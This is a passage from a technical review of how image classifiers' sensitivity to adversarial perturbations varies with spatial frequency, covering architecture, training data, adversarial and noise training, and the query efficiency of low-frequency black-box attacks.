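Tsuzuku and Sato drew the same heat maps for a fully connected multilayer perceptron with two hidden layers of 1,000 units each. On most datasets, unlike the convolutional networks, it had no frequencies at which a single wave changed many predictions. Both kinds of network learned from the same images, so this difference supports the idea that convolution makes networks sensitive to single waves.

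The perceptron's response to single waves doesn't show that it was robust. Ortega Caro and colleagues attacked similar fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 using PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, and the attack succeeded on every image, as it did for their convolutional networks. Single waves may be a poor way to find the perturbations that fool fully connected networks.

Results from transformers partly support the high-frequency argument. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations against vision transformers had more low-frequency energy than those against a ResNet-18 whose training stopped at a similar accuracy of about 80%. Larger patches lowered the frequencies further, as did learning separate weights for each patch in the first layer, which is otherwise a strided convolution. The test with separate weights changes only one part of the network, so it is better evidence than comparing whole architectures.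 The attacks still succeeded on at least 99.7% of images for every transformer.

On ImageNet, Caro and colleagues found that convolutional networks had the highest half-power frequencies, transformers had lower ones, and hybrids fell in between. As with the pretrained models compared earlier, differences in training may explain part of this, and other measurements of transformers conflict with this result.

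*Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias* (Basile, Karantzas and colleagues, 2023) uses learned frequency masks to compare the frequencies needed to classify an image correctly with those needed for its attacked version to remain misclassified. The correlation between the two was 0.60 to 0.66 for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, using a measure that also detects nonlinear correlation and has a maximum of 1. On ten ImageNet classes, it was 0.62 to 0.63 for a ResNet-18 and 0.56 to 0.59 for a transformer.

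The similar values for the transformer suggest that the relationship isn't specific to convolution. Part of the relationship may come from the pictures, because both masks in a pair come from nearly the same image. The study therefore links attacks to the frequencies that networks use, but it doesn't identify why the networks use them.

### Where the linear approximation fails

Many modern convolutional networks average each channel over all positions before the final layer. If such a network were linear, with wrap-around padding and no stride, this average would remove every wave except frequency zero, because all other waves sum to zero across the image. Singla, Ge and colleagues (*Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, 2021) prove more generally that a linear classifier whose output doesn't change when the image shifts can separate classes only by their average brightness.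 The linear networks of Gunasekar and colleagues avoid this limit because they end in a fully connected layer, which can treat each position differently.

Real networks with average pooling respond to waves of nonzero frequency because of their activation functions. On an otherwise blank image, a wave of amplitude a has an average of a/π instead of zero after passing through a ReLU, so pooling no longer cancels it. The ReLU also creates new waves at multiples of the original frequency, so frequencies no longer pass through the network separately. The first layer's gains still determine how much of an added wave reaches the first ReLU. Beyond that point, the linear theory is only a guide, and its predictions need checking against measured profiles.

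Singla and colleagues also give an example in which convolution's symmetry creates a weakness at the lowest frequency. One class is a single gray image with a white dot, and the other is the same image with a black dot instead. Suppose the image has 1,024 pixels and the dot differs from the gray by 1. An unrestricted linear classifier can place its boundary at a distance of 1 from each image. A shift-invariant linear classifier can use only the total brightness, so changing every pixel by 1/1,024, a total distance of 1/32, is enough to reach the boundary. They extend the example to nonlinear shift-invariant networks using results on infinitely wide networks. In their experiments on real datasets, shift invariance also reduced robustness.

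## What does the training data contribute?

A classifier's frequency profile depends heavily on its training images. When researchers filter or corrupt those images, or swap their low and high frequencies, the network's sensitivity usually moves toward the frequencies that still help tell the classes apart. This explains much of the difference between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet profiles, but the datasets also differ in image size, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

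### Which frequencies predict the label

Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on severely filtered images. With only the lowest frequencies left, the images looked like blobs of color, yet accuracy was above 30%, compared with 0.1% for guessing among a thousand classes. With only the highest frequencies left, accuracy was about 50%, although people could see almost nothing in the images until the researchers rescaled the pixel values. Both ends of the spectrum therefore help predict the label.

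*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) reports a similar result for networks that guess which large dataset a picture came from. Networks trained on only the low or only the high frequencies of gray-scale pictures, split at a radius of 40 cycles, came close to the accuracy they reach without filtering.

Networks trained only on the high frequencies of CIFAR-10 images classify ordinary test images poorly. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained one network on images filtered to keep only frequencies up to 5 cycles, and another on images with only the frequencies from 10 cycles upward. On ordinary test images, the first scored 86.6% and the second 15.3%. In *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) kept only frequencies above 12 cycles. Their network learned to classify 98% of its filtered training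 images but only 10% of ordinary test images, which is chance level.

But ordinary images contain strong low frequencies, which were missing from these networks' training images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained a network on two versions of CIFAR-10 together, one with only low frequencies and one with only frequencies of 8 to 15.5 cycles in each direction. It scored 57.3% on high-frequency test images. High frequencies in CIFAR-10 therefore contain a lot of label information, and the scores of 10% and 15% probably come mostly from the mismatch between training and test images.

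A network may also fail to use useful information. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues removed the lowest frequencies, up to 6.5 cycles in each direction, from MNIST. A ResNet-18 trained on the remaining detail scored 98.7% on images filtered the same way. One trained on ordinary MNIST scored only 15.7% on those images, and its decision boundary was far from the data in high-frequency directions. Low frequencies are enough to classify nearly every MNIST digit, so the loss is close to zero before the network has learned much from the weaker high frequencies.

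Lin and colleagues distinguish the power of each frequency, which mainly affects when a network learns it, from its consistency within a class, which mainly affects how well the network uses it to tell classes apart. Similarly, in the earlier two-frequency example, a wave's power sets its learning speed, while its final weight also depends on its covariance with the label.

### Fine detail against visible content

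Wang, Wu and colleagues show eight CIFAR-10 test images that a ResNet-18 classified correctly. They split each image into low- and high-frequency parts at a radius of 12 cycles. The network misclassified the low-frequency parts, even though they looked almost the same as the originals to a person, and correctly classified the high-frequency parts, which were barely visible.

The eight images are selected examples, and most CIFAR-10 images behave differently. Krishnamachari and colleagues tested ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on images filtered to keep only frequencies up to 11 cycles, as did Jo and Bengio (2017) in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*. The networks still classified about 70% to 78% of the images correctly.

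Wang, Wu and colleagues also use such images to argue that accuracy and robustness conflict. If a network labels an image correctly but labels it differently when the fine detail is removed, removing the detail is itself a successful perturbation. This argument applies only if the limit on perturbation size allows all of that detail to be removed, so it doesn't explain why much smaller perturbations succeed.

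In their experiment with shuffled labels, they trained the same network on the same images, once with the correct labels and once with random ones, and tested it throughout training on low-pass filtered training images. With correct labels, the network classified about 40% of images correctly after one epoch when only frequencies up to 4 cycles remained. With random labels, it learned almost nothing that worked on those images, even after 300 epochs. The preference for low frequencies early in training therefore depends partly on the link between smooth structure and the labels, and a general tendency of gradient descent can't fully explain it.

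### Surface statistics

Jo and Bengio asked whether networks learn the content of images or merely statistical regularities that training and test images share. They made two altered versions of CIFAR-10 in which people could still recognize the objects. One kept only frequencies up to 11 cycles, and the other was missing a random 10% of its waves, with the same waves missing from every image. A 200-layer residual network made the following errors:

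| Training images | Test: ordinary | Test: low-pass | Test: random waves missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low-pass | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random waves missing | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three kinds | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

Low-pass filtering raises the ordinary network's error by 18 percentage points. Lost information explains little of this, because a network trained on low-pass images has an error of only 7.1% on them. The network trained on images with random waves removed has the largest gap, 28 points. Reducing the depth to 92 layers changed these gaps very little.

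On SVHN, the gaps were much smaller despite a much stronger filter. Jo and Bengio kept only frequencies up to 4.25 cycles, about 6% of the waves in a 32 × 32 image, compared with 37% for the CIFAR-10 filter. The error of the network trained on ordinary images rose only from 1.9% to 8.3%. House numbers are still legible as simple smooth shapes, and SVHN networks rely mostly on those shapes.

Jo and Bengio conclude that networks tend to learn surface regularities instead of abstract concepts. Their results clearly show that networks depend on the Fourier statistics of the training images. The broader conclusion about abstract concepts is harder to establish, because a network trained on all three kinds of image did well on all of them. Jo and Bengio suspect that this network had learned only a superficial robustness to these particular filters, but they did not test it on images altered with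 a new filter.

### Changing the training images

Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues tested the effect of training data by changing only the order of the frequencies in each image, whereas comparing different datasets also changes the labels, objects and cameras. They took the DCT of each image, swapped the low and high frequencies, transformed the result back into pixels and trained classifiers on these images. The swap loses no information, but it makes the images unrecognizable to people.

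In networks trained on ordinary MNIST and ImageNet, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones. Training on the swapped images reversed this pattern. A ResNet-50 reached 68.1% accuracy on swapped ImageNet, compared with 76.2% for a pretrained ResNet-50 on the ordinary version. The reversal wasn't exact, so architecture may still have some effect. For CIFAR-10, where margins were already fairly even across the spectrum, the swap made little visible difference.

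Convolution can adapt to the swap because changing the sign of every second kernel weight reverses the order of the kernel's gains across frequencies. For example, the blurring kernel (1, 2, 1)/4 becomes (1, −2, 1)/4, which detects detail.

A trained network can also lose its sensitivity to a frequency band. When Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues continued training the network from the two-version experiment on low-frequency images alone, its accuracy on high-frequency images fell to 10%, and its margins at high frequencies grew large. After more training on both versions, accuracy recovered to 59%. The network therefore stayed sensitive to the band only while its training images contained useful content there.

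Krishnamachari and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Models trained on images with severe noise, blur, JPEG compression or pixelation were more sensitive to lower frequencies than models trained on clean images. Training on Stylized-ImageNet, which replaces the textures of ImageNet pictures with those of paintings, had a similar effect.

In the two-frequency example, independent noise of power σ² raises each wave's power from λ to λ + σ² but leaves its covariance with the label, c, unchanged. The final weight becomes c/(λ + σ²), so the noise has the same effect as the weight penalty in the earlier example and shrinks the weights of weak waves most.

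Blur can raise or lower the weight on the fast wave. Suppose it multiplies the wave's strength by b, where b is less than 1. The wave's power becomes b²λ and its covariance bc, so without noise the final weight is c/(bλ), which is larger than before. But the model also learns the wave more slowly, by a factor of b², and a little noise can make the final weight smaller instead. With b = 0.1 and noise of power 0.01 added after the blur, the weight is about 0.5, compared with 2.5 for an unblurred wave with the same noise. Krishnamachari and colleagues trained with a weight penalty, which would act like this noise. Their result for blurred images is consistent with the example only if training is short enough, or noise or regularization strong enough.

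### Frequency shortcuts

A frequency shortcut is a small set of frequencies that is enough for a network to recognize a class. *What do neural networks learn in image classification?* reports experiments with synthetic images in which one class had useful content in every frequency band. Networks still recognized that class after some of the bands were removed.

Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, developed a search fast enough for all of ImageNet. It divides the spectrum into patches and draws many random selections, each containing 60% of the patches. For each selection, it filters training images to keep only those frequencies and measures the network's loss on each class. The best selections go on to the next stage, which uses smaller patches. After six stages, about 5% of the frequencies remain, since 0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047. On a ResNet-18,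 the search takes about 9 days, compared with an estimated 354 days for an earlier method that tests one frequency at a time.

The researchers count a class as having a shortcut if the network recognizes enough of its images from these frequencies alone. Both convolutional networks and transformers had such shortcuts. In the strongest case, "window screen", a ResNet-18 recognized 66% of the ordinary images but 94% of the filtered ones.

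That increase has two possible explanations. The network may depend on the fine grid of a window screen, which other parts of the picture normally obscure, or the filter may make almost any picture look like a grid. The measure covers only images of actual window screens, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Doing so would also require knowing how often the network labels filtered pictures of other classes as window screens.

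Many of these shortcuts use real properties of photographs, so they also work on new images but become unreliable when the style of the image changes. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio found that classes with shortcuts had higher accuracy than other classes on a newly collected ImageNet test set and on images with noise, blur or weather effects, but lower accuracy on cartoons, paintings and toys, where the usual textures are missing.

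Classes with shortcuts also had higher accuracy under the single-step FGSM attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The researchers take this as a sign that shortcuts can improve adversarial robustness. But these classes were easier for the networks even without an attack, and the comparison covers only four models and one fairly weak attack.

Shortcuts can also lie in low frequencies, not just in fine detail. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) identifies such shortcuts in fields where texture should determine the label. In those fields, networks trained on images with some frequencies removed came close to the accuracy of large pretrained vision models. The paper also recommends applying the same processing, such as JPEG compression, in training and in use. This is consistent with the drops in accuracy that Jo and Bengio measured when the processing differed.

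### Image size as a confound

The highest horizontal or vertical frequency in a CIFAR-10 image, 16 cycles per image, is a low frequency in a 224-pixel ImageNet image. A "high-frequency" CIFAR-10 model and a "low-frequency" ImageNet model may therefore respond to structure of the same size relative to the image.

The problem affects one of the most direct comparisons of datasets. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, removed random frequencies from one band of the training images and then tested the networks on ordinary images. They numbered frequencies from 0 to 63, as in JPEG's 8 × 8 pixel blocks. If they also applied the transform to such blocks, the lowest band, 0 to 15, covers a very different range in each dataset:

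| Dataset | Image width in pixels | Fastest wave in the lowest band | Accuracy lost when 90% of the band is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 32 | 10 cycles | about 2% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 | 20 cycles | about 10% |
| ImageNet | 224 | 70 cycles | about 35% |

For ImageNet, the "low" band includes every horizontal and vertical frequency that a CIFAR-10 image can contain, and many more. Removing it should do more damage on ImageNet even if the two datasets had similar content, so the large loss there is weaker evidence of a difference in content than it may seem.

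Maiya and colleagues tested the effect of image size by shrinking ImageNet and Tiny ImageNet images before training. They report that the gradients still favored low and middle frequencies, unlike those of CIFAR-10 models. Image size alone therefore doesn't make a model favor high frequencies. But block frequency is measured relative to pixels, not to the whole image. A wave that repeats every 8 pixels has 28 cycles across a 224-pixel image and 7 across a 56-pixel image. So if a profile keeps the same block frequencies after the images shrink, it has shifted in cycles per image. To separate the two scales, one could train the same network on the same photographs at several sizes and plot every profile in cycles per image.

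CIFAR-10 and SVHN images are the same size, so comparing them avoids the problem. In *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021) found that SVHN images have a narrower spectrum than CIFAR-10 images, with both the spectrum and the useful information concentrated at low frequencies. They trained networks with a penalty on differences between the outputs for an image and its low-pass version. Under a PGD attack with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.03, these networks reached up to 41% accuracy on SVHN but showed no robustness on CIFAR-10. The architecture also differed between the datasets, so the data may not account for the whole gap. But Krishnamachari and colleagues used ResNet-50 for both datasets and still found opposite frequency profiles.

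### How far the data explain the disagreement

Dataset differences explain most of the disagreement between SVHN studies and CIFAR-10 studies. They probably also explain much of the disagreement between CIFAR-10 studies and ImageNet studies, but no experiment has measured how much of that disagreement comes from image size.

Differences in training data can't explain conflicting results on a single dataset. On CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found fairly even margins across the spectrum, while Krishnamachari and colleagues found a gradient peak at high frequencies. The second profile shows ring totals, which favor high frequencies, so the two results may be compatible. The conflicting results for transformers on ImageNet also need another explanation, such as differences in the measure, architecture or training recipe.

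## How do adversarial training and data augmentation shift the sensitivity?

Adversarial training makes classifiers much less sensitive to high frequencies, and training on noisy images has a similar but usually weaker effect. Both methods improve robustness to noise but can lower accuracy on foggy or low-contrast images. Adversarially robust models tend to be sensitive mainly to low frequencies, but experiments that give a model this profile by other means have produced little robustness.

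### Why noise affects weak waves first

Pixel noise has equal power at every frequency, while photographs have far more power at low frequencies. Noise that barely changes a low-frequency component of a photograph can therefore completely hide a high-frequency one. Weak high-frequency components are also easier for an attacker with an ℓ2 limit to remove, because canceling a component takes a perturbation with the same ℓ2 norm. A component of norm 0.1 takes a perturbation one-tenth as large as a component of norm 1 does.

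In the earlier two-frequency example, the waves were uncorrelated, so noise could only lower their weights. In real images, coarse and fine structure often indicate the same class. Suppose, then, that the label y has variance 1, the slow wave has strength y + n₁ and the fast wave has strength 0.1 · (y + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are independent errors of variance 1. After training with noise of power σ² added to each wave, the best linear model has these weights:

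| Noise power σ² | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of slow wave | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| Weight of fast wave | 3.33 | 2.01 | 0.45 | 0.07 |

The weight on the fast wave falls sharply. The weight on the slow wave rises at first, because the model must depend more on it when the fast wave becomes unreliable. Training on noise can therefore increase sensitivity to low frequencies as well as reduce sensitivity to high ones.

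Adversarial training has the same effect in this example. For a linear model with weights w, the most damaging perturbation of length ε points along w and increases the size of the error by ε‖w‖. Training then minimizes the average of

½(|error| + ε‖w‖)².

If the errors follow a bell curve, setting the derivative to zero gives

w = (Σ + μI)⁻¹c,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the waves, c lists their covariances with the label, and μ depends on ε. This is also the solution for random noise of power μ. In the example, a limit of ε ≈ 0.11 gives μ = 0.1 and makes the two weights equal. That limit is slightly below the fast wave's typical strength of 0.14.

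An adversarial perturbation can have this effect with a much smaller ℓ2 norm than random noise. On a CIFAR-10 image, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 per pixel value has an ℓ2 norm of about 5.5, but its typical size along any one direction is only 0.1. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 1 can put the whole perturbation in the most damaging direction.

### The measured profiles

Yin and colleagues compared a standard CIFAR-10 model with one trained with Gaussian noise and one trained adversarially. For the Gaussian noise, they chose a new standard deviation between 0 and 0.1 for each training batch. On the Fourier heat maps, the noise-trained and adversarially trained models made far fewer errors than the standard model at higher frequencies but more at the lowest ones. On filtered noise that contained only waves of up to one cycle in each direction, the standard model's error rate was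 less than half that of either of the others. On ImageNet, training with noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 also improved robustness at high frequencies and reduced it at low ones.

Krishnamachari and colleagues also found, using gradient spectra, that adversarially trained models were most sensitive to low frequencies. This held on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and with several architectures. Training with noise of standard deviation 0.1, however, shifted the spectra only slightly.

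The two results for noise are compatible, because these spectra show only each frequency's share of the gradient. If noise training shrinks the gradient at nearly every frequency, errors on the heat map can fall a lot while the shares barely change. Low-pass filtering also suggests that noise-trained models still rely on fine detail. The noise-trained model of Krishnamachari and colleagues did almost as badly as the standard one on CIFAR-10 images filtered to keep only frequencies up to 5 cycles.

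Karantzas and colleagues used their learned masks to compare VGG11 networks trained with different augmentations. Adversarial training shifted the mask toward low frequencies, though more in some directions of the frequency grid than in others. Randomly rescaling the training images also shifted it toward low frequencies, while randomly rotating them shifted it toward middle and high frequencies.

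Random translation had no clear effect, although a calculation by Karantzas and colleagues for a one-layer network suggested a shift toward low frequencies. They trained only one network per augmentation, so differences between training runs may explain some of these results.

### Gains on noise, losses on fog

CIFAR-10-C is a set of CIFAR-10 test images with common corruptions, each at five levels of severity. Yin and colleagues measured the spectrum of each corruption by subtracting the original image from the corrupted one. Fog and reduced contrast mainly change low frequencies, while noise and many kinds of blur have a larger share of their power at high ones. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five severities:

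| | Standard | Gaussian noise | Adversarial training | AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 96.3% | 93.7% | 87.3% | 96.9% |
| Shot noise | 67.7% | 92.3% | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7% | 79.1% | 82.1% | 88.4% |
| Fog | 90.0% | 71.9% | 72.6% | 94.6% |
| Contrast | 82.3% | 57.0% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| Average over 15 corruptions | 77.3% | 82.9% | 81.0% | 86.1% |
| Mean corruption error (lower is better) | 100 | 98 | 108 | 64 |

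Mean corruption error divides a model's error on each corruption by the standard model's error, averages these ratios and multiplies by 100, so it gives a lot of weight to corruptions that the standard model handles well. Adversarial training raises average accuracy by almost 4 percentage points but results in a worse mean corruption error than standard training. On brightened images, for example, the error rises from 5.1% to 13.0%, a ratio of about 2.6.

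Adversarial training reduces accuracy on low-contrast images more in some experiments than in others. Yin and colleagues cite earlier work by Nicolas Ford and colleagues in which it cut accuracy at the most severe contrast level from 85.66% to 55.29%. In their own experiment, it lowered accuracy on contrast by an average of only 5 points, less than the 9 points lost on unaltered images. They found clearer losses on fog with adversarial training (17 points) and on contrast with noise training (25 points).

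One experiment tested whether frequency itself causes the trade-off by placing fixed filters in front of the network instead of adding noise in training. On CIFAR-10, a low-pass filter raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 89.3% but lowered it on contrast from 82.3% to 69.2%. On ImageNet, a high-pass filter raised accuracy on fog from 57.2% to 64.6% and on contrast from 44.5% to 49.1%, but lowered it on Gaussian noise from 44.9% to 39.8%. Restricting the frequencies that reach a model can therefore produce the trade-off in both directions without noise in training.

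AutoAugment avoids most of the trade-off. It uses image transformations that an automatic search selected for accuracy on unaltered images. Yin and colleagues removed its brightness and contrast changes so that the training images would not contain the corruptions they were testing. The reduced version improved accuracy on every CIFAR-10-C corruption except pixelation, where accuracy fell from 73.2% to 70.7%. On 12 ImageNet corruptions, it raised average accuracy from 50.9% to 58.8%, compared with 57.4% for noise training. The AutoAugment model was still less robust than the standard model at some frequencies.

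### Noise with the spectrum of fog

If a corruption's spectrum determined which training helps against it, training on noise with fog's spectrum should help against fog. Yin and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 by giving each wave a random strength whose typical size matched that of the fog corruption. Accuracy fell at every severity:

| Fog severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
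| Standard model | 96.1% | 94.8% | 94.0% | 90.7% | 74.3% |
| Trained on fog-spectrum noise | 90.9% | 87.3% | 81.2% | 71.8% | 46.3% |

The model had become more robust to single low-frequency waves, so the training had changed its profile as intended. Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can do without high frequencies more easily than low ones, because photographs have most of their power at low frequencies. This may explain the lower accuracy in light fog, but it doesn't fully explain why the gap grows from 5 points to 28.

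Another likely reason is that a spectrum of average strengths omits the positions of the waves. The waves in fog line up to form a smooth haze that reduces the scene's contrast, while those in the artificial noise have random, independent strengths. A model can therefore learn to handle this noise without learning to recognize objects through haze.

### Penalizing parts of the gradient spectrum

Noise and adversarial training change the profile indirectly. Krishnamachari and colleagues instead add a penalty to the training loss based on P_k, the share of the gradient's power in ring k. Their low-frequency version minimizes

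cross-entropy + γ · Σ P_k, summed over k > N/6,

where N is the image width and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Cross-entropy is the usual classification loss. The penalty applies above about 5 cycles for CIFAR-10 and above about 37 for 224-pixel images. Two other versions confine the gradient to middle or high frequencies, and a fourth spreads it evenly by maximizing the entropy of the shares. The penalty depends on the input gradient, so each training step needs an extra backward pass through the network.

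The low-frequency penalty had a large effect on how well a CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 classified low-pass filtered images:

| Training | Unaltered | Up to 11 cycles | Up to 7 cycles | Up to 5 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 78.1% | 24.9% | 18.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 94.5% | 84.4% | 32.4% | 19.5% |
| Adversarial training | 81.6% | 80.2% | 76.1% | 67.5% |
| Low-frequency penalty | 87.1% | 86.2% | 84.4% | 78.3% |

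The penalized model loses less than 9 points under the strongest filter, but its accuracy on unaltered images is about 8 points below the standard model's. The effect on clean accuracy depends on the dataset. On 25 ImageNet classes, the penalty lowered it by only 0.2 points, and the version that spreads the gradient evenly raised it from 84.6% to 88.5%.

Penalizing the gradient can also produce sensitivity profiles that filtering the training images can't, because the penalty restricts sensitivity without removing information from the images. A CIFAR-10 model trained only on middle frequencies scored about 33% on ordinary images, while a model trained with the middle-frequency penalty scored about 90%.

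The results on corrupted ImageNet pictures complicate the explanation of the losses on fog and contrast. At the second of five severity levels, ResNet-50 models trained on the 25 classes had these accuracies:

| Training | Defocus blur | Fog | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.2% | 44.6% | 40.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 38.8% | 35.0% | 27.1% |
| Adversarial training | 58.4% | 13.7% | 18.5% |
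| Low-frequency penalty, γ = 1 | 71.5% | 46.7% | 46.6% |
| Evenly spread gradient, γ = 0.5 | 65.8% | 59.7% | 53.0% |

Both adversarial training and the low-frequency penalty move the gradient's power toward low frequencies, but only adversarial training sharply lowers accuracy on images with fog or reduced contrast. A low-frequency profile is therefore not enough to cause those failures. Adversarial training may also teach a network to respond less to weak signals at any frequency, which could explain them. Reducing contrast weakens every frequency component except the image's mean by the same factor, so the signals may become too weak for such a network.

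### Training on single waves

Gaussian noise contains all frequencies at once. *Fourier-basis functions to bridge augmentation gap*, by Vaish, Wang and Strisciuglio, introduces Auxiliary Fourier-basis Augmentation, which instead adds single-frequency waves to the training images.

 

A random wave is added to each of the three color channels of every training image. The wave's frequency and direction are drawn uniformly, and its strength is drawn from an exponential distribution, so strong waves are possible but rare. The network trains on both the altered and the ordinary images, and the loss is the average of the two cross-entropies. In networks with batch normalization, which rescales features using statistics of the current batch, the altered images have their own normalization layers.

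The method raised a ResNet-18's average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 73.67% to 88.22%, and its accuracy on unaltered images slightly, from 94.15% to 94.69%. Without the separate normalization layers, accuracy was 83.25% on CIFAR-10-C and 92.36% on unaltered images. On the ImageNet version of the benchmark, a ResNet-50 improved from 39.2% to 46.2%. Vaish and colleagues also added the method to two existing augmentation schemes and found that the heat maps improved most at middle and high frequencies.

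The paper describes the altered images as adversarial, but the waves are random and don't depend on the model. The gains on corrupted images therefore don't show that the model is robust to an attacker who chooses the perturbation. Using random waves keeps the computation to about twice that of standard training, compared with eight times for AugMax, which searches for difficult combinations of transformations.

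### Filtering inside the network

A designer can also build a frequency preference into the architecture. Bu, Huang and Cui, in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, insert a module that splits a layer's output x into a low-pass part x̂ and the remainder, and recombines them as

αx̂ + (1 − α)(x − x̂).

The network learns an α between 0.5 and 1 for each channel. At 0.5, the module only halves the signal, and at 1 it keeps only the low-pass part. The filter's cutoff falls gradually during training, from half of the spectrum's length to an eighth.

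Bu and colleagues combine the module with adversarial training and test it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, adding the module to a strong version of adversarial training raised the robust accuracy of a large Wide ResNet from 53.90% to 55.18%. For a ResNet-18 with basic adversarial training, the module raised robust accuracy from 47.42% to 49.26% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 85.13% to 82.90%. These gains are small compared with those from adversarial training itself. The module filters internal features, whose frequencies don't correspond exactly to those of the input image.

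### Does low-frequency sensitivity cause robustness?

The most that a small ℓ2 perturbation can raise the loss depends on the total length of the input gradient, not on how that length is divided among frequencies. If the gradient has length 3 in the low band and 4 in the high band, its total length is 5. Removing the high-frequency part shortens the gradient to 3, while moving that part into the low band keeps the length at 5, even though both changes leave only low frequencies. A shift toward low frequencies therefore improves robustness only if the gradient also becomes shorter relative to the model's margin for error.

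Shao and colleagues tested the causal claim with neurally guided networks, which are ResNet-18 models that learn to classify 50 ImageNet classes while matching recorded activity from one region of the human visual cortex. Guidance from regions later in the visual pathway makes the networks more robust. Across ten guided and control models, robustness rose with the shares of PGD perturbation power below 3.5 cycles (rank correlation 0.87) and between 28 and 56 cycles (0.98), and fell with the share above 56 cycles (−0.81). Subramanian and colleagues had earlier found that people use the band from 28 to 56 cycles to recognize objects.

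The researchers then trained new networks to favor these bands without any brain data. In 30% or 50% of the training images, they randomized the positions of the waves outside a chosen band but kept their strengths. The profiles shifted as intended, with these effects on robustness to PGD:

- Favoring 28 to 56 cycles made the networks less robust, and a stronger bias made the loss larger.
- Favoring low frequencies produced little or no gain, even though it shifted the profiles much more than neural guidance had.
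- Favoring both bands also made the networks less robust than the baseline.

The near-perfect correlation for the middle band therefore did not reflect a benefit from favoring that band. Low frequencies may contribute somewhat to robustness, because scrambling only the waves below 3.5 cycles reduced it more than scrambling only the middle band did.

The scrambling method may also limit the gain. In the earlier example with uncorrelated waves, scrambling the fast wave in half of the images halves its covariance with the label but leaves its power unchanged. Its weight falls only from 5 to 2.5, whereas noise of power 0.1 reduces it to 0.45. A profile measured as shares of perturbation power doesn't show this difference in absolute sensitivity. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the profile isn't a sufficient cause, but it doesn't rule out that a much larger reduction in high-frequency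 sensitivity would help.

In *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, Chen, Ren and Yan measured how much each frequency in an image helps or harms classification. They used the Shapley value from game theory, which here is the average change in the score for the correct class when one frequency is added to a random selection of the others. In a standard CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, high frequencies had strongly negative values on attacked images. In an adversarially trained one, their values were close to zero on both attacked and unaltered images, while low frequencies remained helpful. This agrees with the idea that adversarial training reduces the use of high frequencies.

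But in the same analysis, the standard model had components with large positive and large negative values at every frequency, so a simple cutoff removes helpful content along with harmful content. When Chen and colleagues suppressed high frequencies during TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness, accuracy fell from 47.94% to 45.47% under AutoAttack and from 81.23% to 78.14% on unaltered images. With the same architecture, dataset and attack limit, a learned module by Bu and colleagues raised the robust accuracy of TRADES by 0.4 points. Pushing an adversarially trained model further toward low frequencies can thus help slightly or do harm, depending on what the method removes.

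A classifier can also have a similar frequency profile to adversarially trained models without being as robust. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, trained a linear classifier on the internal features of a frozen diffusion model, which had learned to generate images by removing noise. PGD perturbations against this classifier had little high-frequency content, much like those against adversarially trained models. The classifier withstood small perturbations better than a standard model but was far less robust than an adversarially trained one under larger perturbation limits.

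Huang and colleagues then used these features as an extra target during adversarial training. For a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a million generated images, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 63.35% to 64.09%. The input gradient became shorter overall and shrank most at low frequencies, where the adversarially trained model had been most sensitive. When the target features came instead from a classifier trained on noisy images, sensitivity to middle and high frequencies increased and robust accuracy fell to 62.62%.

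## Why does searching only low frequencies take fewer queries?

Searching only low frequencies saves queries if the target's input gradient has more energy per wave there than it has on average across all frequencies. This can be true even when most of the energy is at higher frequencies, since a band with a tenth of the energy is worth searching if it contains only a hundredth of the waves. In published comparisons, the restriction cuts the number of queries by a factor of roughly 1.4 to 5, which is less than the simplest calculation predicts. Much of the shortfall probably comes from how the attacks choose their steps.

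### Energy per wave

Suppose an attacker measures the slope of the loss along a random direction v of length one. The measurement is more useful when v points nearly the same way as the input gradient g, so that the cosine of the angle between them is large. In a space of d dimensions, the squared cosines between g and any d mutually perpendicular directions add up to 1. Since v is equally likely to point in any direction, its expected squared cosine with g is the average, 1/d. For a 224 × 224 color image, d is 150,528 and the typical cosine is about 0.0026.

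Now suppose the attacker draws v only from a subspace with k dimensions, such as all waves below some cutoff. Only the part of g inside the subspace affects the slope. If the captured energy is ρ², this part has length ρ‖g‖, and the expected squared cosine between v and g is ρ²/k. The improvement over the full space is

gain = (ρ²/k) / (1/d) = ρ²d/k.

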